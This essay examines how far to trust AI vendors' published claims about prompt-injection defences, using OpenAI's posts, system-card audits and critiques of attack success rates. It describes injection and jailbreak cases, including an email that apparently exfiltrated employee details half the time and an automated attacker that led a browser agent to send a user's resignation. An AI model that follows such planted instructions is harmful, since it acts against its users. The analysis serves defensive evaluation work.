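# Vendor Guidance in AI Security: How to Weigh Developers' Defence Claims Against Independent Evidence

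## What is vendor guidance, and why do people rely on it?

Vendor guidance is the material that companies publish about how to defend AI systems and how well their own defences work. The vendors are developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train and sell AI models, and security firms, which sell products such as filters and monitoring to protect other people's models. Together they write most of what practitioners read on the subject.

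Suppose a firm of forty people wants an AI agent to manage its shared inbox. An agent is a model with tools that let it act as well as answer. This one would open messages, draft replies, file attachments and perhaps approve an invoice. Before anyone switches it on, the office manager looks for evidence that strangers can't turn it against the firm by writing to it. She finds a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, and a post on the vendor's website about its defences. She probably also finds a product page with certification badges, but little else.

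The post might be OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, which covers her case. It warns against telling an agent to go through one's email and do whatever seems necessary, because so broad an instruction makes it easier for hostile text in a message to mislead the model. OpenAI says it trains models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, scans for attacks in real time, checks links, and runs agents in sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a hijacked agent can reach). It also has internal and outside experts attack its systems, pays researchers who report security holes, and asks users to confirm consequential actions. These measures are sensible, but the page doesn't give a failure rate for any of them, and OpenAI concedes that its advice to users may not prevent every attack. The office manager now knows what kinds of protection exist, but not whether they are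 good enough for her inbox.

### The attacks in question

She is worried about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in content that an AI system will read, to make it act against its user's wishes. As a harmless example, a supplier's newsletter might include a sentence telling any AI assistant to end its summary with a recipe for banana bread. If the firm's agent summarises the newsletter and includes the recipe, the injection has worked. Models are generally vulnerable to this because they process the user's request and the email's text as one sequence of words, with no fully reliable way to tell which words carry the user's authority. OpenAI compares the attack to phishing, with the model as the target instead of a person.

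In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and looks for an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a fan jailbreaks a model by getting it to print the full lyrics of a copyrighted pop song when its developer trained it not to. Good results on jailbreaks would be of little use to the office manager, because her own staff have little reason to jailbreak the inbox agent, whereas anyone with the firm's email address can try an injection.

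A safeguard is any measure meant to stop either kind of attack, or misuse more generally; "mitigation" and "defence" mean the same thing. How well a safeguard works depends on who is attacking, so security people write down a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. For the inbox, the attacker might be a stranger with a free email account who wants a payment sent to the wrong place, knows which product the firm uses, and can send a hundred messages at almost no cost. A vendor who tested with one message per attacker, written by people who had never heard of the product, tested against a weaker attacker than this one. Vendors usually summarise such tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the testers counted as successes, which means little without the threat model.

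### What vendors publish

A system card accompanies a model's release and tells customers, regulators and journalists what the model can do, what the developer tested and which safeguards come with it. The developer's own staff write it, and normally nobody outside the company has to approve it. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, argues that such documents do not verify a model's safety by themselves, and that their narrower value is in putting particular claims where people outside the company can inspect them. That seems right, though the developer picks the claims. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), staff at the US telecommunications agency NTIA similarly judged that disclosure in general does less for accountability when it has no fixed form and is left to the company's discretion than when it is standard and regular.

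Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* shows how much framing can matter. Michael Riegler and colleagues at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card for those two 2026 models with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. A reader who stopped at the headline would have missed the result that matters most for an inbox. The researchers also saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and they credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors on some other points.

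A defence paper takes the form of academic research. Its writers, many of them vendor employees and some at universities, propose a method, test it and compare it with earlier methods. Some papers go through peer review at a conference or journal, and others go straight onto the web. The purpose is to show that the method works in a setting its inventors chose, rather than to report on a product. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that Perplexity had published research on mitigating prompt injection but no safety evaluation of its AI browser, Comet. Security researchers identified several injection vulnerabilities in Comet during 2025.

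Engineering posts come from product and security teams, and OpenAI's page is a simple example. Any review is internal, probably by the communications and legal departments as well as other engineers. The posts explain how a safeguard works and what customers should do, and they are often the most practical thing a vendor publishes.

The remaining kind of guidance is the product datasheet, now often a "trust centre" on the vendor's website. Marketing and compliance staff write it for buyers, to get the product through procurement. Outside auditors check only its certifications, and a certification such as SOC 2 concerns a company's controls over customer data, which has little bearing on whether an agent will follow instructions in a hostile email. For HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses configure to automate their workflows, Staufer and colleagues found several compliance certifications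 and a mention of penetration testing (hired attackers trying to break in), but no account of the method or results.

### Analysis, peer review and replication

Most of this material is a vendor's analysis, meaning the company chose the test, ran it and decided what to report. Such analysis can be excellent, because the people who did it know the system, had full access to it, and would much rather find a flaw themselves than read about it in the press. But readers often can't tell a careful analysis from a flattering one, and the company stands to lose money if the defence looks weak. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a scheme for scoring safety research on eight principles. Full marks on one of them require researchers to disclose their funding, conflicts of interest and any unequal access, and to spell out what their claims do and do not imply. A vendor's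 conflict of interest is already plain, so the last requirement would help most.

Before a paper passes peer review, a few specialists who had no part in it check it for gaps in the reasoning, missing comparisons and overclaiming. They rarely rerun the experiment, and the assurance that somebody could do so comes largely from the authors. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a paper on reporting standards for research on agents, includes a typical checklist. One question is whether the paper discloses all the information needed to reproduce the main results, regardless of whether the code and data are available. The authors answer it themselves, here with a yes and a short justification. Peer review is therefore decent evidence that a method looked sound to people who know the field, but weaker evidence that a second run would produce the same number.

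A result is replicated when other people obtain it again, though the standard for counting it can be strict or loose. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, uses a rubric of up to ten points. To score ten, the agent must run the right experiment with the correct protocol, data and scale, and its result must match the original by a criterion fixed in advance. If the measure varies by chance, the agent must also average over runs or fix the source of randomness; a single uncontrolled run that meets the criterion scores nine. Before grading, the researchers excluded every paper for which something necessary, such as the model's weights or a dataset, was missing. That step would probably exclude many vendor claims about defences, because the model, the filter and the test attacks are often all private.

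### Why reliance is hard to avoid

Private systems are also the main reason people rely on vendors. Only the developer of a closed model can examine its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and only the company that runs a service can see the attacks that reach it. A vendor that scans live traffic for injection attempts, as OpenAI does, can learn what attackers are currently trying, while university researchers have no comparable data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a partial exception because outsiders can examine the weights, though they still can't see the traffic.

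*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) observes that companies commonly justify these restrictions by citing trade secrets, privacy and security, and that limited access makes it easier for a company to misrepresent how well its system performs. Some of the reasons are good, since a filter's exact rules are useful to people who want to get past it. But the office manager has the same limited access whether the reason is good or bad.

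Outside auditors, whose own independence varies, fill part of the gap. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, lists the obstacles they face as a young reporting culture, limited infrastructure, and too little legal and technical protection for researchers. The firm could also test its own agent, and sending itself the banana-bread newsletter costs nothing. Imitating a patient attacker is harder, and few firms of forty people employ anyone who could do it.

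### How much there is to read

The AI Agent Index is the best count of what vendors disclose about agents. Staufer and colleagues, from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other institutions, used AI research tools to help gather 95 candidate products, then kept 30. To qualify, a product had to act with limited supervision, be publicly available and general in purpose, and need little configuration. It also needed either a large public following or a developer of some size or standing, such as one worth at least a billion dollars. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from public documents, websites and demos, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections; 23% responded in some form, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

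They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. The paper's findings list only four agents with their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but a case study in the same paper counts two, so the exact number is uncertain. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 were empty. The share of empty fields was highest among enterprise agents (66%), which most likely include a business's inbox agent, and lowest among chat agents (44%).

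These counts cover only what was made public. "None found" meant that the annotators found nothing public, and a company may well have tested without disclosing it. The team ran no tests of its own and relied on documents in English and Mandarin. Five of the 30 products on the AI Agent Index website are OpenAI's, so the figure of 25 agents without disclosures is not a count of companies. The market has also changed since the cutoff.

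The Index's annotators recorded only information about the agent, so a product built on a thoroughly documented model could still come out blank. This rule is probably right for a buyer, even if it looks harsh. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer explained that behaviour critical to safety comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model. The office manager's system card is about the model. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Even an honest, well-run test of a model may not support a claim about an agent with access to a mailbox.

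Where documentation does exist, much of it is hard to check. *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule's study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards (shorter forerunners of system cards) on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Mahule used a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported, 20.1% as unsubstantiated and about 42% as in between. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

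The sample differs quite a bit from what the office manager is reading. Hugging Face mostly hosts models that people can download, while she is renting a closed one, and HELM's reports come from university evaluators, not vendors. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that only 9,555 of roughly 98,000 models on Hugging Face had anything in the field for a safety-risk assessment, which suggests that only a minority of developers there make safety claims.

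The scale grades only the support a document offers for a claim, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true. Sorting claims into three categories also takes judgement, and the abstract gives neither the number of scorers nor their rate of agreement. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% around the overall figure, which is almost exactly what one gets by treating the 412 claims as independent draws. But the claims come from 92 documents, and those in the same document presumably resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

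A smaller audit from the same conference, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, used documents closer to what a buyer would read. Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and checked whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. About 13 claims (21%) passed Chaudhury's custom rubric. The test is stricter than Mahule's, and Chaudhury presents the sample as a proof of concept, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The reasons for failure are more useful than the rate. They were mostly ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to the setting in which the developer ran it. A vendor could fix the first two by writing more carefully, but the third usually follows from keeping the system private.

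## Which vendor claims can be taken on the vendor's word?

Whether to believe a vendor's claim depends partly on the vendor, but more on whether anyone could find out that the claim was false. If OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it sends an email, many customers will notice when it doesn't. But no customer can disprove a security firm's claim that no agent is safe without a filter, however long their own agent runs without one. Cormac Herley, who was at Microsoft Research and so writing from inside a vendor, explained the source of this difference in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016).

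### What observation can refute

A theft shows that an account was insecure, but no one can tell from an untouched account that it will stay untouched, because it may have a weakness that no one has found yet. Many people accept this, but Herley says in IEEE's interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* that they overlook the direct consequence, which is that nobody can ever show a defence to be unnecessary.

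Suppose a security firm sells a filter for the office manager's inbox agent. The firm might claim that the filter is sufficient for safety, meaning that no agent with it will ever be hijacked. A single hijacked agent with the filter would refute this. Or the firm might claim that the filter is necessary, meaning that every agent without it will eventually be hijacked. To refute that, the office manager would have to find an agent that has no filter and will never be hijacked. But she can't observe that an agent will never be hijacked, since that depends on everything that will ever happen to it, so no observation can refute the claim.

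Herley mentions that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the claim that somebody will guess such a password, because somebody still might. A claim with a deadline, such as "somebody will guess it within a year", would be refuted if nobody had guessed the password by the end of the year.

A vendor can easily move from claiming that a filter is enough to claiming that it is necessary, because the same evidence supports both claims. If a thousand firms use the filter and none has an incident, the vendor can fairly count this as evidence that the filter is enough. The vendor can then add that every firm needs one, and nothing that happens later will correct that claim.

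Herley considers several ways round the problem, but none justifies the claim of necessity. One is to define security as passing a checklist. Anyone can then verify that an agent passes, but an attacker may still get through by trying something the checklist omits, and nobody can show that a safe agent has to pass. Another is mathematical proof, which relies on assumptions about what attackers can and can't do. A successful attack may disprove an assumption that attackers can't do something, but nothing can disprove an assumption that they can.

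More often, people make the weaker claim that a measure "improves" security. A comparison could support this by showing that agents with the filter are hijacked less often than agents without it. But if the comparison finds no difference, the vendor can answer that the filter is a second line of defence, which helps only when the first fails. Or attackers may have found an easier route for the time being. Or the attack may be too rare for the study to detect an effect. Herley points out that if one user in a million falls victim each year, researchers would probably have to watch millions of users for several years. Any of these answers may be true, but if the vendor can always give one of them, no result can count against the claim.

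His remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. In his notation, the claim becomes roughly Outcome(X | condition) > Outcome(not X | condition), where the bar means "given that". For the filter, the condition might be that a stranger sends the agent a specified type of message. If agents with the filter then obey the stranger as often as agents without it, the claim is false. The condition has to be definite. If it is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", the vendor can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

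AI vendors can follow this advice much more easily than the people who wrote password rules could. They can set up the comparison themselves by sending the same thousand hostile messages to an agent with the filter and to one without it, and repeat it whenever the product changes. The test wouldn't settle what real attackers will do, but it would give some evidence of whether the filter works. A vendor who says only that a filter "improves security" has skipped a fairly easy way to support the claim.

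### Why lists of recommended defences keep growing

A newly discovered attack can add a defence to a list of recommendations, but Herley argues that no observation can remove it. The list therefore grows until people can't follow it. For instance, using a separate password for each account stops a breach at one site from spreading to another, but someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

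These lists also don't rank their advice by importance. Herley argues that nobody can say whether it matters more to avoid writing passwords down or to change them regularly, because each recommendation rests on its own assumptions and has no measured effect to compare. He cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed greatly over which advice to users mattered. A US government response team and the software-security nonprofit OWASP called such items "tips" or "best practices", but in Herley's view recommendations with these labels contain no claim that could be tested.

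The office manager has the same problem with her agent. She will find advice on vendors' pages to add a filter, restrict the agent's accounts, narrow its instructions, approve its actions and watch its logs. If she can give this one afternoon a week, she needs to know how much each measure reduces the expected loss, which she can't work out from a list.

### How well the argument holds up

Herley and Paul van Oorschot, a computer scientist at Carleton University, made the asymmetry part of a broader complaint in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017). They argue that security researchers neglect habits that other scientists take for granted, such as saying what evidence would prove them wrong. They stand by the original argument, but some of the material they collected suggests that the asymmetry is less absolute in practice than in theory.

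The rule that staff must change their passwords on a schedule assumes that a thief who has the old password can't easily work out the new one. Herley and van Oorschot cite a 2010 experiment in which Zhang, Monrose and Reiter found that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. The experiment doesn't strictly refute the rule, because a defender could still call it necessary for some other reason. But it did refute a reason that people relied on, and a sensible organisation would take that as grounds for dropping the rule. Evidence can therefore justify removing a measure from the list, provided that whoever recommended it said what it was supposed to achieve. The one-way growth that Herley describes happens when recommendations come with no reason, or with a very vague one.

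A vendor's claim that a defence is sufficient is harder to refute than it may seem. Herley and van Oorschot discuss the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that no test examines a claim in isolation, because the result also depends on assumptions about the equipment and the set-up. When researchers get past a filter, its vendor can reply that they used last month's version, turned off a setting, or gave the agent permissions that no real customer would grant, and sometimes the vendor will be right. For the claim to mean anything, the vendor has to specify the version, the configuration and the definition of failure before anyone runs the test.

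If nobody has broken a defence yet, how much that counts in its favour depends on how severely it has been tested. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whose idea Herley and van Oorschot also describe, calls a test severe if a claim would be unlikely to pass it unless the claim were true. A filter that stops a thousand attacks its makers had already studied has passed an easy test. If it holds for a month against skilled people who earn money by breaking it, that is better evidence, though still not proof. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) makes a compatible proposal, that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories must. Popper, from whom Herley takes the idea of falsifiability, refused to say that a theory had earned even tentative acceptance by surviving severe tests, but someone who has to decide soon whether to switch on an agent needs a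 more practical standard.

### Kinds of claim and the evidence they need

Vendors' statements about how a product works are the safest to accept. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode as an optional security setting for users at higher risk. According to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI rolls out Lockdown Mode to more ChatGPT users*, the mode limits access to the web and to external services. An administrator can turn it on and check whether that access is restricted. Such claims need only precise documentation and, where possible, something the customer can try. Customers can't observe some mechanisms, such as a model's training, but a vendor has little to gain by inventing one. However, the fact that a product has a safeguard does not mean the safeguard stops many attacks.

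When a vendor reports a test result, readers need to know the

 threat model, which attacks the testers used, how many times they tried, which version they attacked and how they decided that an attack had worked, as well as the number itself. A vendor's own figure can be quite useful when it comes with these details, since another team could try to repeat the test, but it is only anecdotal evidence otherwise.

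Reports of what the vendor has seen in use are the most valuable and the hardest to check. They need to give counts over a stated period and explain how the vendor detects attacks. Successful attacks that nobody notices are missing from the vendor's records, so the reports probably understate how often attacks succeed. To estimate how many attacks it misses, a vendor could plant harmless test attacks among real traffic and publish how many its monitoring caught.

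Advice to customers needs a reason, a condition under which it should help and, ideally, evidence that customers who follow it are harmed less, though such evidence is rare. An admission that something remains unsolved needs the least proof, because vendors don't usually exaggerate their own weaknesses, but its usefulness depends on detail. "No defence is perfect" is true of every product, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

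### OpenAI's post of March 2026, statement by statement

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) contains examples of all these kinds, sometimes within one paragraph.

OpenAI begins by reporting that the most effective injections seen in real use increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people by deceit) more than simple commands planted on a web page. It adds that models have become less vulnerable to the simple commands as they have become smarter. OpenAI is in a good position to know, but it gives no counts or dates and doesn't define "effective". The deceptive attacks might have gone from a tenth of the total to a fifth, or to nearly all of it. It's reasonable to accept that attacks are shifting in this direction without assuming anything about how far.

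The only success rate in the post is for a single 2025 attack on ChatGPT, which outside security researchers reported to OpenAI. The attack was an email that looked like routine office business and tried to get an employee's personal details sent elsewhere. OpenAI says that in testing it worked 50% of the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails. The post doesn't give the number of tries, the model version, the safeguards that were running, or whether the attack still works. The number of tries matters because five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 81%, while 500 in 1,000 would put the true rate within about three points of 50%. Researchers also tend to report attacks because they work, so this one is a poor guide to the average. OpenAI has credibly admitted that a realistic attack got through often enough to matter.

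The headline of an article in the Japanese trade press, @IT's *ChatGPTを「AIへのプロンプトインジェクションは防げない」前提で守る方法 OpenAIが解説* (2026), soon repeated the figure without its context. It ends by saying, in effect, that the AI follows malicious instructions with 50% probability. The article's text describes the particular email and request, but someone who read only the headline would mistake the figure for a general failure rate, which OpenAI never stated.

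OpenAI criticises "AI firewalls", which security firms sell to stand between an agent and the outside world and sort incoming content into hostile and harmless. OpenAI says these systems don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie and the filter often lacks the necessary context. This reasoning is plausible, since a request to forward an employee's details might be fraud at one firm and routine at another. But "usually" implies a rate, and OpenAI names no product, test or number. "Fully developed" is also vague. If any attack that the filter catches is counted as not fully developed, the claim can't be false. Herley and van Oorschot illustrate the same trick with the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge.

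OpenAI isn't neutral here, since it would like customers to rely on the protections in its own product. It also scans for attacks itself, according to *Understanding prompt injections*, though its scanners may well see more context than a separate filter would. The office manager shouldn't cancel a filter based on this passage, but she could reasonably ask the vendor how the filter performs on deceptive messages that contain no obvious command.

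The post's main advice is to assume that some manipulation will succeed and to limit the damage. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie or make threats, so the worker's employer caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails instead of trusting the worker to see through every story. With an AI agent, OpenAI looks for a "source" (a way for an attacker to influence the system) that connects to a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). For example, a hostile email is a source, and the ability to send information to a third party is a sink.

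OpenAI gives no data for this advice either, but the advice does well by Herley's standard because it includes the condition. If the firm's payment system refuses any invoice above £200 without a second signature, an agent that has been fooled can't approve a false invoice for £20,000 by itself, and the office manager can test the cap by submitting one. Checking that a more complicated design enforces its limits takes more work. OpenAI goes further when it writes that such systems "show themselves to be effective" against both injection and social engineering, but it provides no results to support that claim.

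For a buyer, the most important sentence in the post is about attempts to make ChatGPT pass secrets from a conversation to someone else. OpenAI says that in most of the cases it is aware of, these attacks fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. This is probably true, but it is compatible with almost any level of risk. "Most" could mean 51% or 99.9%, and the difference matters to a firm whose attacker can send a hundred messages. Two sentences later OpenAI calls the exceptions "rare", but it gives no number there either. "Cases" might be individual attempts, types of attack or reports from researchers, and the cases OpenAI is "aware of" exclude any theft that nobody noticed. To know that the attacks fail because of safety training, rather than because they were clumsy, one would want to try them on a model without that training.

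For those exceptions OpenAI has built Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says the same mechanism covers navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, its AI browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research, its research tool. These claims describe how a product works, and a customer can check part of them with made-up data. The post has no detection rate, although OpenAI refers readers to a separate post and paper about the mechanism. As OpenAI describes it, Safe Url deals with information leaving the conversation, so it wouldn't obviously help if the inbox agent approved a false invoice.

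OpenAI ends by recommending that anyone who connects a model to other software ask what controls a human in the same position should have, and build those. This advice is sound and easy to follow. OpenAI also predicts that a "maximally intelligent" model will resist social engineering better than a human agent, though it adds that this won't always be feasible or cost-effective. The prediction has no date, so by Herley's reasoning nothing can refute it. If a future model does worse than a person, OpenAI can say that the model wasn't maximally intelligent.

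### The case for trusting vendors

Posts like this contain information that nobody else has, even if they also serve as marketing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes testing that outsiders can't do. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the browser's agent, using reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own successes and failures. Before settling on an attack, the model could try it in a simulator, study a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise it. OpenAI doesn't disclose those reasoning records to outside users.

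According to OpenAI, the automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing campaign or in outside reports. Some attacks led the agent through harmful tasks with tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox misled the agent into sending the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. A university team could also build an automated attacker, but that attacker could not learn from the agent's private reasoning and would probably have less computing power than OpenAI's.

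OpenAI can use the attacks it sees in live traffic for training. If it reports that attackers have started to imitate office correspondence, an office manager should warn her staff without waiting for a peer-reviewed count.

Vendors also have a reputational reason not to overclaim. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, researchers began testing it at once, and within hours some had shown that a few words in a shared document could influence its behaviour, as Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* recounts. A promise of immunity would have been publicly discredited the same day. Herley's asymmetry helps the buyer here, because outsiders can publicly refute the boldest claims of sufficiency, and a vendor that expects this has good reason not to make them.

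Vendors sometimes volunteer bad news about themselves. Lawyers call this an admission against interest and tend to find it more credible than a flattering statement, because people seldom invent things that hurt them. In the December post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also acknowledged that the browser's agent mode expands the "security threat surface", which could discourage people from using it.

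People with no stake in Atlas agree that prompt injection is a continuing problem. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido expects it to remain a long-term problem. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, called it an unresolved problem in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

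This agreement makes the admission more believable, but it also means that OpenAI conceded less than the headlines implied. Earlier in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already warned that such attacks may never be fully mitigated, as Fox News notes, so denying it would have been more embarrassing than admitting it. OpenAI also can't be proved wrong, because nobody can observe that an agent will never be fooled by any injection. Admissions about particular failures, such as the 50% figure or the resignation letter, are more useful to a buyer, and a current failure rate for the product on sale would be more useful still.

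### Where the trust runs out

The access that makes OpenAI's findings valuable also prevents anyone else from seeing what it left out. In the December post OpenAI demonstrated an exploit that it had already used to strengthen the browser. It didn't report how often the automated attacker succeeded before the update or after it. The new agent might have resisted slightly more attacks than the old one, or nearly all of them. OpenAI must have had some such numbers, because the training method depends on recording which attacks work. It may have had a decent reason to keep them private, since a high remaining rate would encourage attackers. But a vendor that mostly publishes problems it has fixed will look good whatever the state of the problems it hasn't. (Outside testers can be selective too if they depend on the vendor's money.)

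Vague wording has a similar effect, even when every sentence is true. OpenAI says that its process shows "early promise", that it can "materially" reduce real-world risk, and that it should make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. It's hard to think of a result that would contradict any of this. Another team with access could test a more specific claim and find it wrong, such as this one with made-up numbers: "Across 500 fixed scenarios, with the same computing budget, the attacker succeeded in 40% before the update and 12% after it." Even a claim that specific wouldn't answer Eriksen's objection. He told Nolan that this kind of testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying dynamic, and that he doubts the trade-off makes sense for everyday users yet.

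Admissions can also move responsibility from the vendor to the customer. OpenAI said the problem would not go away and advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to check its confirmation requests carefully. In February 2026 it added Lockdown Mode and put "Elevated Risk" labels on certain features, and by June it was extending Lockdown Mode to personal accounts. These options help customers, but customers now decide how much risk to accept, usually without a failure rate to guide them. If an employee mistakenly approves a payment on the fiftieth confirmation request of the day, the vendor can point to its advice to check requests carefully.

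Herley thought waste was most serious when a measure keeps using up resources, such as people's effort. Checking confirmation requests takes effort every time. In 2017 Herley and van Oorschot knew of no trials showing that people fare better if they heed browsers' certificate warnings or stay alert for suspicious links. OpenAI could probably run a similar trial for agents by varying how often ChatGPT asks for confirmation and planting harmless test attacks to see how many users approve them. Until some vendor publishes such a trial, the office manager has good reason to limit what the agent can reach, because she can see for herself how that caps a loss. The advice to review every request carefully depends on how attentive her staff will be late in the day, and OpenAI has published no evidence about that.

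## What does an attack success rate tell you?

When a vendor does publish a failure rate, it is usually an attack success rate. The figure depends on the attacks, the number of tries, the version tested and the product's settings. It also depends on the judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack worked) and on whether the testers divide the successes by tries or by scenarios.

Suppose a vendor tests the office manager's inbox agent in 200 scenarios, each with its own hostile email and attack goal, such as getting the agent to approve a false invoice. The vendor runs each scenario ten times because a model's behaviour varies between runs. If 40 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 2%. But those 40 successes might come from four scenarios in which the attack worked every time, or from 40 scenarios in which it worked once. The attack worked at least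 once in 2% of scenarios in the first case and 20% in the second, so in the second case the vendor could honestly publish either 2% or 20% as its attack success rate.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested conversational attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning on the model's reasoning mode roughly halved the attacks' success rate, a drop of more than 40 percentage points, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The mode is off by default, and Cisco's researchers saw no public benchmark or model card that reported such a difference.

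The surface, meaning the place where hostile content reaches the model, makes a similar difference, so Claude Opus 4.6 has no single attack success rate. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model gives a rate of 0% in one coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported.

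### When a comparison makes sense

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when comparing two attack success rates makes sense. All six researchers work at Microsoft, so this paper also comes from a vendor.

The researchers treat an attack success rate as an estimate. Testers observe a limited set of attacks, but a buyer wants to know how likely success is across all the attacks of that kind that someone might make. Statisticians call this probability the estimand. The researchers define it with a threat model that has three parts: a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of the goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. If two tests differ in any of these, they may be estimating different things.

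Their first condition for a comparison is conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands are worth comparing. For example, if a new drug's two-year survival rate is higher than an old drug's three-year survival rate, that doesn't show the new drug is better, however large the trial. The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that each test accurately measures its estimand. A confidence interval doesn't show that either condition is met, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

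Published research often fails the first condition. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an established method. But they gave the new method 392 responses per request and picked the most promising one, while the established method got only one response. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so we can't tell from these two rates whether the new method is better.

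Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the reported advantage came from repetition. They sent 100 requests to two older open-weight Llama models under 49 settings and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. With one response per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose under the settings that made the output more random. Randomness barely changed the average chance that a single response would succeed, but it gave a small chance to many requests that had practically none, which made at least one success in 49 tries more likely for those requests.

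Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at a large published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, each of which had about 50 tries per request. On one of the models in that study, the best method had a success rate of 88%. When they repeated the original requests 50 times each without any jailbreak, they reached 83%. The five-point gap isn't exact because they used a different judge, but repeated attempts alone probably explain much of the best method's success.

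The same comparison had a validity problem. Its 160 test requests were supposed to violate the developers' usage policies, but one of them asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might in seven, and wouldn't in two. A high "success" rate on such requests mostly shows that the model answers ordinary questions. A vendor testing an inbox agent can make a similar mistake by counting an unwanted banana-bread recipe as a failure equal to an unauthorised payment.

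*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows that changing the test settings can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On one small open-weight model, an attack that wraps requests in fiction succeeded on 32% of them with one response each, while an attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses each. When both attacks were allowed up to five responses per request, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The researchers note that they also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The study is also small, with 50 requests, three models and no repeat of the full experiment. Even so, the first pair of success rates alone was not a good reason to be confident that the rewriting attack was stronger.

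None of this applies to tests meant only to find weaknesses. One success proves that an attack is possible, however many other attempts fail, and Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt this kind of work from their criticism.

### What happens after a hundred tries

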